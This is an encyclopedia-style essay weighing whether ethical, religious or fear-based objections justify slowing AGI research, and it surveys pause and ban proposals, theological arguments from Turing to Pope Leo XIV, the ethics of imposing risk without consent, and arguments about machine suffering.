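# Should ethical objections, religious belief or fear of the unknown slow research into artificial general intelligence?

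## What would be slowed, and on what grounds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some people think researchers should slow down or stop before they succeed, whether for moral or religious reasons or simply because they fear a machine whose effects nobody can foresee. Others think these concerns should shape the work without slowing it, because delay also does harm. For example, people would keep dying of a disease that AI would have helped to cure.

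As of December 2026, AI does a growing share of AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, named this as the main reason progress had sped up since the summer and called for a slower pace. Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, quickly agreed, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

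### AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed definition of AGI. One reason, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), is that many definitions come from companies that sell AI models and tie the term to what their own models do. Some definitions are based on work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including one common in surveys of experts, which requires a system to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Others are based on mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and vision. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Those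 models have since been superseded, but their zero scores show how the two kinds of definition can give different results. A system might do a good deal of professional work and still fail a test of general intelligence because it cannot retain what it learned last week.

This matters for anyone who wants research to stop short of AGI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that current models may already have reached a kind of AGI, since Claude, the company's model, writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. If she is right, it is too late for a rule against building AGI, but if Hendrycks and colleagues have the better definition, AGI might still have been years away when they wrote.

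The best-known call for a ban concerns superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not mention AGI, so in principle a person could support the ban and welcome AGI. In practice the two are hard to separate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to prevent the world from building superintelligence before anyone knows how to do it safely. But the agreement would stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

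### Strong AI

"Strong AI" is commonly used as another name for AGI, but the philosopher John Searle used it differently. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he defined strong AI as the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things, and weak AI as the modest claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes the weak view that machines can act intelligently from the strong view that those acts can be real intelligence.

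Searle rejected strong AI using a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese is locked alone in a room with stacks of Chinese writing and an English rule book that matches symbols to other symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules and passes symbols back. With practice the answers become as good as a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the person lacks, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system understands, including the rule book and scratch paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese. A critic can insist that a second system, which does understand Chinese, now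 exists inside the person's head, but Searle thought this assumed what was in dispute.

If Searle was right that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, AGI in the ordinary sense could still arrive, since it is defined by what a system can do, and the person in the Chinese room answers every question correctly. Objections to making minds would not apply to a computer that only runs a program, though Searle did allow that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. The objections to making powerful machines would be unaffected, because a system that doesn't understand chemistry in Searle's sense may still produce a workable recipe for a nerve agent.

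*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The moratorium would cover work on a weak system that could suffer, but not work on a very capable one with no prospect of experience. How much AGI research it would stop depends on how people interpret "knowingly risks". Someone who thinks large models might be conscious will take the phrase to cover most frontier research.

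### Which activity, and how far

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing at least four activities. Basic research is the search for better learning methods and for explanations of how AI systems work. Training applies a method to large amounts of data and computing power to produce a model. Deployment makes the model available to users, and adoption is its use by institutions such as hospitals, armies and schools. Frontier research, which extends what the most capable systems can do, includes training larger models and some basic research.

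A reason to slow adoption need not be a reason to slow research. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries on whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who agrees has a reason to keep AI out of targeting decisions, but not necessarily a reason to stop laboratories from training better models, which might equally be used to read X-rays. Stopping that training would also leave armies with the models that exist today. An objection to AI weapons supports stopping research only with a further premise, for instance that armies will use whatever laboratories produce and no law will prevent it. That premise may be true, but it needs its own defence. Metzinger's worry applies to research directly, because any suffering during training would occur whether or not the model was ever released.

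People have proposed slowing, pausing and banning frontier research. A slowdown lowers the pace of research, a pause stops it for a limited time, and a ban stops it with no end date. The proposals are narrower than their names suggest.

The slowdown considered here is the one Amodei proposed. Companies would keep training models, but would take the time to align each one (make it pursue the aims its makers or users intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable.

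In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter urging laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

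The main text calling for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers will keep the technology safe and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Scher and colleagues worked out what such a prohibition might involve. They would forbid any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. They would also restrict some research on algorithms, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. People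 could go on using existing AI systems.

### Intrinsic and consequential objections

People may object to building AGI because they think it is wrong in itself (an intrinsic objection) or because of the harm it may cause (a consequential objection). Ethicists have long divided objections to other technologies this way. In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, Comstock found no good basis for the intrinsic objections to modified crops, and thought the objections from harm had some merit but too little to justify giving up the crops. Ordinary opinion about AI seems to divide along similar lines. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorted people's written reasons for accepting or rejecting uses of AI into those that weigh costs against benefits and those that apply a rule about what is right.

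Ethical objection, religious belief and fear of the unknown can each take either form.

| Ground | Intrinsic form | Consequential form |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical objection | To make a mind for use as a tool is wrong, however well it turns out. | AGI may kill people, take away their livelihoods, or suffer. |
| Religious belief | Only God may create minds. | AGI may harm people whom believers have a duty to protect. |
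| Fear of the unknown | The revulsion people feel is a sign that the act itself is wrong. | Nobody can rule out disaster, so builders should wait until somebody can. |

Religious people can object on secular grounds. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute presented faith leaders among the backers of the 2025 statement, and the concerns it listed were mostly ones an atheist could share: lost jobs and freedoms, national security, and extinction. Some theological claims about machines are also not objections to building them. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing discussed the claim that machines *cannot* think, because thinking belongs to the soul. Fear is the hardest of the three grounds to classify. Most of it concerns outcomes, so Comstock counts the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against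 serious harm before it has been proved, among the objections from harm.

The pace an objection can support depends on whether it is to AGI itself or to its consequences. If building AGI is wrong in itself, building it slowly is also wrong, and a six-month pause only postpones the wrong. People who hold this view should want a ban with no conditions for lifting it, unless they also think large enough benefits could outweigh the wrong. The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting its ban, and proof of safety would meet one of them. Objections to AGI's consequences can support any pace, depending on the facts.

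### Where the two sides part

People who oppose halting research over such concerns rarely dismiss the concerns themselves. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, but denied that the only options were to hold back development or proceed recklessly. On this view, developers can lower the risks by building systems well, which they learn to do by working on real ones, and each year of delay leads to deaths. Advocates of caution answer that society can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Scher and colleagues add that regulators of nuclear power and other industries already require strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely than the one many experts see in AI.

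They disagree, first, about the size of the risk. Catastrophe risk is the probability that launching AGI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything, and Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. These figures describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. Amodei also objects to treating the odds as fixed, since they depend on how developers build AI.

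People also disagree about how much the benefits are worth. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing benefits. The size of that loss depends partly on how much good people can still get from existing systems.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. But he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk from AGI, because researchers can learn far more from current models. Some opponents of delay extend his point about 2023, arguing that if safety methods come out of progress in AI, slowing that progress would delay those methods too. Scher and colleagues expect the necessary safety work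 could take decades.

Much also depends on whether others would continue the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to be global. Amodei has much the same worry, that authoritarian states might build AI first, but concludes that nobody should stop.

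The remaining disagreement is over who may decide. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and the signatories of the 2025 statement would keep the prohibition in place until the public strongly supports lifting it. Neither position settles whether a majority may stop research for religious reasons that many citizens do not share. This is the only one of the five disputes that matters in practice to people with an absolute intrinsic objection, because no estimate of risks, benefits or foreign competition could make building AGI right in their view.

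## Religious objections to building AGI

The best-known religious argument about thinking machines is that nobody can make one, because only God gives souls. Some believers think trying to make one usurps God's role, or that enthusiasts have turned AGI into an idol. Pope Leo XIV instead argues in his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, that societies should adopt AI more slowly so that it serves human dignity, but he also asks for more scientific research.

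### Only God gives souls

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called this the theological objection. As he put it, the argument has three steps:

1. Thinking is something the immortal soul does.
2. God has given every human being an immortal soul, and has given none to animals or machines.
3. Therefore no animal or machine can think.

The premises describe only what God has done so far, so they don't support a conclusion about what machines can ever do. To reach that conclusion, the objector has to add that God cannot give a machine a soul, or never will.

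Turing rejected every part of the argument but answered it in theological terms. He wrote that if God cannot give a machine a soul, then God is not omnipotent. Turing granted that even God can't make one equal to two, but thought he could surely give a soul to an elephant, probably along with a mutation that improved its brain enough to serve the soul. He thought the same was true of machines. People find a machine with a soul harder to accept, but in his view this only means they think God is less likely to consider the circumstances suitable for giving it one.

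Turing also answered the worry that building such machines is irreverent. He thought engineers would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Philosophers have mostly thought the objection very weak, but Bringsjord (2010) defended it in *God, souls, and Turing* and concluded that Turing's response fails. The reply from omnipotence shows at most that God *could* give a machine a soul, so a believer can accept it and still hold that God has chosen not to.

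The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* restates the theological objection using substance dualism, the view that the mind is a non-physical thing joined to the body. On this view, building a body never guarantees a mind, because God decides which bodies get one. This claim is more modest than the argument Turing answered, and easier to defend. But it leaves open that God will give minds to some computers, and a believer has little evidence that he is against it.

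In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter argues that people who believe in souls should take seriously the possibility that AI systems could have them. If humans have souls and someone eventually builds AGI, he puts the chance that some AI systems will have souls at more than about 25%, though he doubts anyone should be confident that they will.

In one of his arguments, we imagine meeting aliens made of green goo who use language, build machines and make art, and whose nervous systems handle information somewhat as ours do. Few people who believe in human souls would rule out that these aliens had souls too. A computer that resembled us as closely would also differ from us in what it was made of. To treat the two cases differently, a believer has to name something a soul requires that the aliens have and the computer lacks.

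Cutter also asks why human bodies have souls and rocks do not. A human body takes in detailed information about its surroundings, stores memories and can express subtle thoughts through its actions. A soul joined to a rock would have almost nothing to perceive with and no way to act. Cutter suggests that a soul may join any physical system organised well enough to work with one. If so, a machine organised like a human brain would have a soul too. He admits that this is speculative, and notes that digital computers are deterministic for all practical purposes and that a soul with free will may need a body that isn't.

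Someone could test for a soul in a machine by running the same program on two computers in the same physical state and giving them the same inputs. Without a soul at work, the outputs should match, so if engineers had ruled out hardware faults, a difference would be evidence that something non-physical had made a choice. Matching outputs would be weaker evidence against a soul. A person who started out 50% confident that a soul was at work, and who thought a soul had an even chance of producing a difference, would drop only to one in three.

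None of this gives a reason to slow research if the theological objection is sound. Strong AI in Searle's sense would be impossible, and nobody needs to slow down to avoid the impossible. AGI could still arrive, and it would be just as dangerous without a soul. The objection might even remove one reason for caution, if whatever lacks a soul also cannot suffer. (Many people who think animals have no souls still think they suffer, so that step needs an argument.)

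If Cutter is right, a believer should think there is a fair chance that AGI would have a soul and therefore deserve moral consideration. He asks whether it is permissible to create such a being for use as an instrument, and whether designing it to like being used makes this better or worse. Anyone troubled by these questions has a reason to delay building AGI, or at least to avoid the designs most likely to have souls.

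Some Christian writers see no need to defend the theological objection. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, Bjork found no sound basis for the supposed conflict between strong AI and biblical teaching about the soul, human worth and the image of God. He concluded that Christian theology has no stake in whether AI is limited, and also considered how a biblical understanding of persons could inform AI research. In *Digital Souls*, Hoskins (2016) thought Christians were free to disagree about machine consciousness, depending on what they take the soul to be.

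Turing suspected that the objection was also popular because people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, since then they are in no danger of losing their position. This may explain why the argument that machines cannot think so often comes from people who would rather nobody tried to build a thinking machine. It does not refute the objection, since people can believe true things for bad reasons.

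### Playing God

People who accuse researchers of playing God sometimes mean only that the researchers are taking decisions whose consequences they can't foresee or control. An atheist can agree with that. It is a warning about risk and overconfidence, and researchers could answer it by learning more. The religious charge is different:

1. Some acts belong to God alone.
2. Making a mind is one of them.
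3. Therefore people do wrong if they make a mind, or try to.

The argument that only God may create minds goes further than the usual warnings, because it implies that even success would be wrong. Suppose a laboratory built an AGI that had a mind, never harmed anyone and cured Alzheimer's disease. Someone worried about pride or risk would have to admit that things had turned out well, but someone who accepted this argument would say that the laboratory had still taken something that was God's. The argument therefore supports a permanent ban.

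The weak point of the religious objection is its claim that only God may make minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one possible basis for this claim, which is that scripture describes humans as made in God's image, and perhaps only God can make things in God's image. But Turing compared building thinking machines to having children, because parents also bring new minds into the world. A believer can answer that in Genesis God tells people to be fruitful and multiply, but doesn't tell them to build thinking machines. That answer works only if people need God's permission for each new thing they make. Few believers think they need it for vaccines or printing presses, so they need some reason to treat minds differently.

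One reason might be that parents do not usually design a child or have one in order to sell its labour, whereas an AI company would design an AGI and build it for that purpose. This is a serious objection, but it concerns how makers treat what they have made, and an atheist could raise it in the same words.

The charge is also hard to reconcile with the claim that only God gives souls. If so, no laboratory can take that power from him, and engineers who try will build a machine without a mind. A believer can hold both views only by objecting to the attempt itself, or to the attitude behind it. Somebody who accepts Searle's argument can't use the charge against AI companies unless those companies are at least trying to make minds.

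Critics of AGI often turn to the Tower of Babel, whose builders wanted its top to reach heaven. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, calls it the closest thing to AGI in the Bible. He reads it as a story about delusion, because the builders would always have had further to go however high they built, and he expects AGI to fail through the same arrogance. He points out that the builders gave up because God confused their language, not because God destroyed the tower.

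The story of Babel can also be read as God stopping a human project that was working. In Genesis 11:6, he is concerned that nothing the builders plan will now be impossible for them, so he stops them because of what they might go on to achieve. On this reading, the story is more useful to someone who wants to halt AGI research. But it still doesn't tell anyone which projects to limit, since believers continue to use bricks and common languages, as the builders did.

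### AGI as an idol

Dembski's main charge against AGI is idolatry, which depends less on what anyone builds than the Babel comparison does. He argues that an idol is a lesser thing that people put in place of a greater one and are expected to revere. In his view, humans are greater than the machines they make because God made humans in his image, but AGI's enthusiasts treat a machine as greater than humans and ultimately as a substitute for God. He concludes that AGI is an idol and that the only legitimate response is to destroy it.

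Dembski wants to end belief in AGI through humility rather than a ban. He thinks an idol's power lies in what people believe about it, so AGI can be an idol whether or not anybody ever builds it. He calls AI a legitimate field of study and AGI a religious ideology, and insists that his essay is mainly philosophical and scientific.

In his example from the Book of Isaiah, a man cuts down a tree, burns part of the wood to cook and keep warm, and carves the rest into a god, which he worships. Isaiah does not object to cutting down the tree or cooking with the wood. Similarly, a hospital might use an AI model to read X-rays while someone elsewhere prays to the same model. The charge of idolatry would apply to the prayer, but gives no reason to train fewer models unless capable models reliably tempt people to worship them.

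Some of the evidence that AGI's enthusiasts worship it is anecdotal. Dembski cites reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned effigies and led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the company, and he quotes Altman's description of AGI as a "magic intelligence in the sky". These anecdotes could simply reflect an odd office culture. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) has better evidence from the books that made AGI popular.

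Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil soon and give people glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil reject that God, but they expect technology to free people from their bodies soon, let them live forever as software and bring back the dead as detailed simulations. They think this is inevitable, and Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest". Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, describes parts of Silicon Valley where people still see AI in terms of salvation or extinction.

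Dembski is right that some people hope to get from AGI what others hope to get from God. Their hopes are also an argument for speed, since people who die during a delay would lose their chance of living forever. But this argument depends on the disputed premise that a copy of a person's mind would be that person, so it gives no reason to hurry to anyone who thinks the copy would be somebody else. None of this is an objection to the work of a researcher who wants a better cancer drug and has no interest in living forever as software.

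Dembski also argues that AGI is unattainable. He describes recent progress as confined to particular domains, such as generating text, driving and playing games. That description is out of date now that AI does a growing share of AI research. He asks whether AGI would stop being an idol if it exceeded every human capability, but sets the question aside because he sees no evidence that this will happen.

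Dembski notes that Pascal's calculating machine may have done some arithmetic better than Pascal, but nobody would say it was a higher kind of being. The same could be true of every other ability, so AGI might outperform people at every task and still not deserve their reverence. This reasoning gives him a more durable position than predicting that AGI will never be achieved. It also takes his charge of idolatry beyond the secular warning against trusting a machine that might be wrong, because he can argue that people should not worship a machine even if it is always right.

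### Leo XIV and human dignity

Leo's encyclical carries more weight for Catholics than any earlier Vatican document on AI. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the earlier note *Antiqua et Nova* came from Vatican departments and laid the ethical groundwork, while the encyclical has the full authority of the Church's social teaching. Leo launched it himself in May 2026 alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

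The argument that bears on pace is roughly this:

1. Every person has a dignity that does not depend on what they can do, and technology should serve it.
2. A society needs time, and political power, to judge whether AI is serving it and to change course if not.
3. AI is spreading too fast for that.
4. Therefore societies should take up AI more slowly, and politics should be able to slow things down.

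In paragraph 106, Leo calls for "a slower pace in adopting AI". A hospital could do this by waiting two years before letting a model decide which patients to see first, and no laboratory would have to stop training models. Leo also asks for more scientific research and writes that human innovation can share in divine creation, so he cannot think that making powerful new things in itself intrudes on God's role. A Catholic who thinks AGI research is playing God therefore needs a reason that applies to AGI in particular.

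Journalists have described Pope Leo's position in stronger terms. In *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, Winfield reported for the Associated Press that the encyclical called for robust regulation and "a slowdown of the technology". In *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Wysocki (2026) wrote that the pope had been talking about a pause long before that September's alarm over AI. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have gone much further than slower adoption.

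Leo's wish for politics that can slow things down gives more support to the stronger reading, because a government with that power could use it on laboratories as well as on hospitals. But wanting a government to have that power is different from wanting it to act now, and whether it should act depends on the danger. When reporters asked Leo in September 2026 about catastrophic risks from AI, he did not call for a halt. He said he was not in panic mode and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. Winfield also quotes him as wanting political leaders, AI leaders and others to come together and look at "what could be down the road".

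Leo was more specific on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to scientists at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he said the future of AI is not predetermined. This contradicts Moravec and Kurzweil, and any proposal to slow research depends on it being true. He also said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and gave target lists and border-control databases as cases where a person may become a mere data point. He asked for AI that serves the common good, and for effective international institutions to put familiar ethical principles into practice. These points would restrict how people use AI, but they would restrict research only if those institutions chose to.

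Leo also told the scientists that "machines are tools, not persons". He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a "faceless entity". That is a good reason to keep companies liable for what their systems do, but it doesn't show that no machine could be a person. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite without denying that the dog feels pain, and it could treat AI companies the same way. Leo's statement is categorical, and he and Cutter disagree on this point. If a believer should give even a 25% chance that AGI has a soul, then treating every future machine as a tool risks doing to some of them what Leo does not want done to people.

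### Other traditions

Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, allows manufactured things to be sacred, contrary to the assumption behind the idolatry charge. Geraci explains that *kami*, a spiritual power much like the sacred, can be present in trees, rocks, rivers and things people make. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests performed rituals when robots arrived in factories, and workers offered the machines flowers. In 1928 a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. Dembski would presumably call that idolatry, but Geraci describes it as fitting easily into Japanese religious life.

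The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, or potential for buddhahood, within them. Geraci cautions that this is a weaker claim than it seems, because Mori thinks the Buddha-nature is in everything and has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will become conscious. Parts of Japan also hold yearly rituals for printing blocks. Viewing robots as sacred in the way printing blocks are gives no particular reason to build AGI or to stop, but it does counter the idea that building a sacred object insults heaven. Hindu priests similarly perform a rite that invites a deity's life-breath into a newly made temple image.

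Judaism and Islam, like Christianity, prohibit idols, but not all of their texts treat making life as forbidden. In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the fourth-century rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The passage contains no rebuke of Rava. Just before this story, Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. In the Qur'an, Jesus shapes a bird from clay and breathes into it, and it comes alive with God's permission.

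A well-known hadith, or report about the Prophet Muhammad, points the other way. In it, the makers of images will be punished on the Day of Resurrection and commanded to give life to what they created, which they cannot do. Applying this to AGI would require showing that a computer program is an image of a living being. All of these texts are many centuries older than the computer, and a believer today could draw on them for either side.

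### Which arguments need faith

A simple way to sort these arguments is to remove the religious premise from each and see whether the conclusion still stands.

| Argument | Premise of faith | If that premise goes | Pace of research it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot think | Thinking needs a soul, and God gives souls only to humans. | The conclusion falls. | No slowdown |
| Making a mind usurps God | God has kept the making of minds for himself. | The conclusion falls. A warning about overconfidence survives. | A ban on trying to make minds |
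| AGI is an idol | Reverence belongs to God. | People can still have secular reasons not to defer to machines. | No slowdown by itself |
| AI is spreading too fast for human dignity | People have dignity because God made them in his image. | The conclusion stands if dignity has another basis. | Slower adoption, and slower research only if the dangers call for it |
| Invention shares in God's creation | God gives people a part in his creative work. | The conclusion falls. Ordinary reasons for research survive. | No slowdown |

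Only one argument here would directly require a ban on research, and nobody outside the faith has reason to accept it. That is a considerable obstacle if its supporters want the ban to be law. The argument from dignity requires less and can persuade many more people. A secular reader might accept all of Leo's practical requests about armies, borders and institutions without reading the encyclical.

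In a remark reported in USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, Pope Leo said that an exclusively ethical approach to AI is not enough and that people have to return to the question of what a human being is. He may have a point about AGI, because some secular accounts base human dignity on abilities such as reasoning and planning. Anyone who accepts such an account will have to extend dignity to a machine that reasons and plans as well as a person, or find another basis for dignity. Leo thinks human dignity comes from God, so on his view it would not diminish even if machines surpassed people at everything.

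## Moral objections that do not depend on religion

An atheist can also object to building AGI on the grounds that developers are risking everyone's life without permission. Other objections are that developers may create minds that suffer, that even a safe AGI would take away people's work and standing, and that it would give a few companies or governments power over everybody else.

### Risking lives without consent

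*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5 to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four, and nobody knows the odds. Unlike the driver, Altman would also be taking the risk without asking the people exposed to it.

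The argument against AGI research has four steps:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent, unless it is a risk of the kind people may ordinarily impose on each other.
2. AGI research exposes everyone to a risk of death, and few people have consented.
3. This is not a risk of the ordinary kind.
4. Therefore AGI research is wrong, even if nobody dies in the end.

Using AI does not amount to accepting a chance of extinction, although some people reply that the public has consented by using it. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals has not agreed to that risk, and can't agree to it for a neighbour who has never used one.

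The exception for ordinary risks is necessary because nearly everything people do puts others in some danger. If everyone had an absolute right against risk, a single resident could stop the town from driving. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions, permitting risks below some threshold and requiring compensation whenever someone infringes the right. It finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right seems doomed unless someone can specify the threshold.

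Even without an exact threshold, the reasons people put up with traffic are fairly clear, and all four apply less well to AGI research. A single trip is very unlikely to kill anyone. Most people who face the risk also travel by road, so they get something in return. Insurers pay the victims, and voters can remove the politicians who set the speed limits.

The first objection is that the risk is far too large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests using the space shuttle as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put it at about 1 in 100. Many experts give AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, which is ten times the engineers' figure, and the shuttle carried only people who had agreed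 to fly.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who thinks the current risk is well above 10%, warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk under 2% would mean limiting the risk from each release to about 1 in 1,700. The real risks are probably not independent, since developers learn something from each model that does no harm, but a limit still has to cover every company's models combined.

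A very low limit on risk would not settle the matter either. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because the same kind of arithmetic can make it seem wrong to cross the street, which has some tiny chance of setting off events that end in a world war.

Drivers expose each other to similar dangers, but a farmer in Malawi poses no comparable danger to an AI company and owns none of its shares. The developers do share the risk from AGI with everybody else, and a cure for cancer might eventually reach everybody too. Nobody could compensate the dead after a catastrophe. Companies could pay people in advance, perhaps with a share of their profits, but without agreement they would still be forcing the risk on them.

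The remaining question is whether the public has authorised the research. Häggström rejects a requirement that every individual consent, because it would give everyone a veto and would have stopped most of the technology that made societies rich. He instead asks for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this in August 2025. A legislature that regulates AI companies and lets them continue has arguably given permission on behalf of its own citizens, but not people abroad.

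Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and thought it very unlikely, though their report recommended further work. The people in charge went ahead with the test without asking the public, and the atmosphere did not ignite. We now know that it couldn't have, but they did not know that, so the good outcome doesn't show that they were entitled to take the risk.

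The best reply to the argument from consent is that stopping research also exposes people to a risk of death without asking them. Someone with an incurable cancer has not agreed to wait for the treatment that AGI might bring. Decker goes further in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone alive will die anyway unless AGI prevents it. Decker would therefore accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than give up AI, and describes extinction as "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". That view makes more sense for a person of ninety than for a child of eight, who would lose most of a life. It also doesn't show that Decker may choose for other people. A dying patient may take an experimental drug that has a 10% chance of killing her, but that doesn't entitle her to give it to everyone else without their consent.

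The patient can complain that a pause would also impose other people's choice on her. Defenders of the pause usually answer that endangering people is worse than failing to help them. This answer works well for a laboratory that stops voluntarily, but less well for a government that bans research, because the government would be preventing others from helping, like someone holding back a lifeguard. Holding back a lifeguard is sometimes right, for example if the rescue would probably drown several other swimmers, but then the size of each danger matters and consent no longer decides the question.

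The argument from consent supports pausing research that adds substantially to catastrophe risk until the risk is small or the public has knowingly accepted it. It doesn't support a ban that would stay in force whatever the public wanted, or a halt to work on a model that can only predict how proteins fold.

### Making minds that may suffer

Metzinger argues for a moratorium until 2050 because research might create machines that suffer. He thinks nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the universe without a very good reason, and conscious machines could add to it enormously and irreversibly, since there might one day be many more of them than people. Without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, nobody can calculate this risk, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without understanding it. He also assumes that preventing suffering is more important than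 creating happiness.

He worries that suffering might be profitable. If a system learned faster because it desperately wanted certain experiences to stop, the company that built it would have an advantage over its competitors.

Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own. Some of those states must be bad for it, in the sense that it wants them to end. It must also be unable to step back from them and see them as mere representations. He claims that a system that fails any one of these conditions cannot suffer, but not that a system that meets all four will. Engineers might therefore try to build systems that fail at least one, such as a robot that registers damage and avoids it but has no self to which the damage feels bad.

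Beckers, in *AAAI*, short for "an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence", argues for a ban on developing conscious AI. He addresses people who already believe that AI could become superintelligent and that it could suffer:

1. If an AI could be far more intelligent than any human, it could also suffer far more than any human.
2. Humanity can be certain of preventing this by never trying to build a conscious AI.
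3. Causing suffering is worse than causing an equal amount of pleasure is good, and the difference grows with the amount.
4. An AI's suffering matters as much as a person's.
5. Therefore the benefits to humans cannot justify the risk, and humanity should not try to build a conscious AI.

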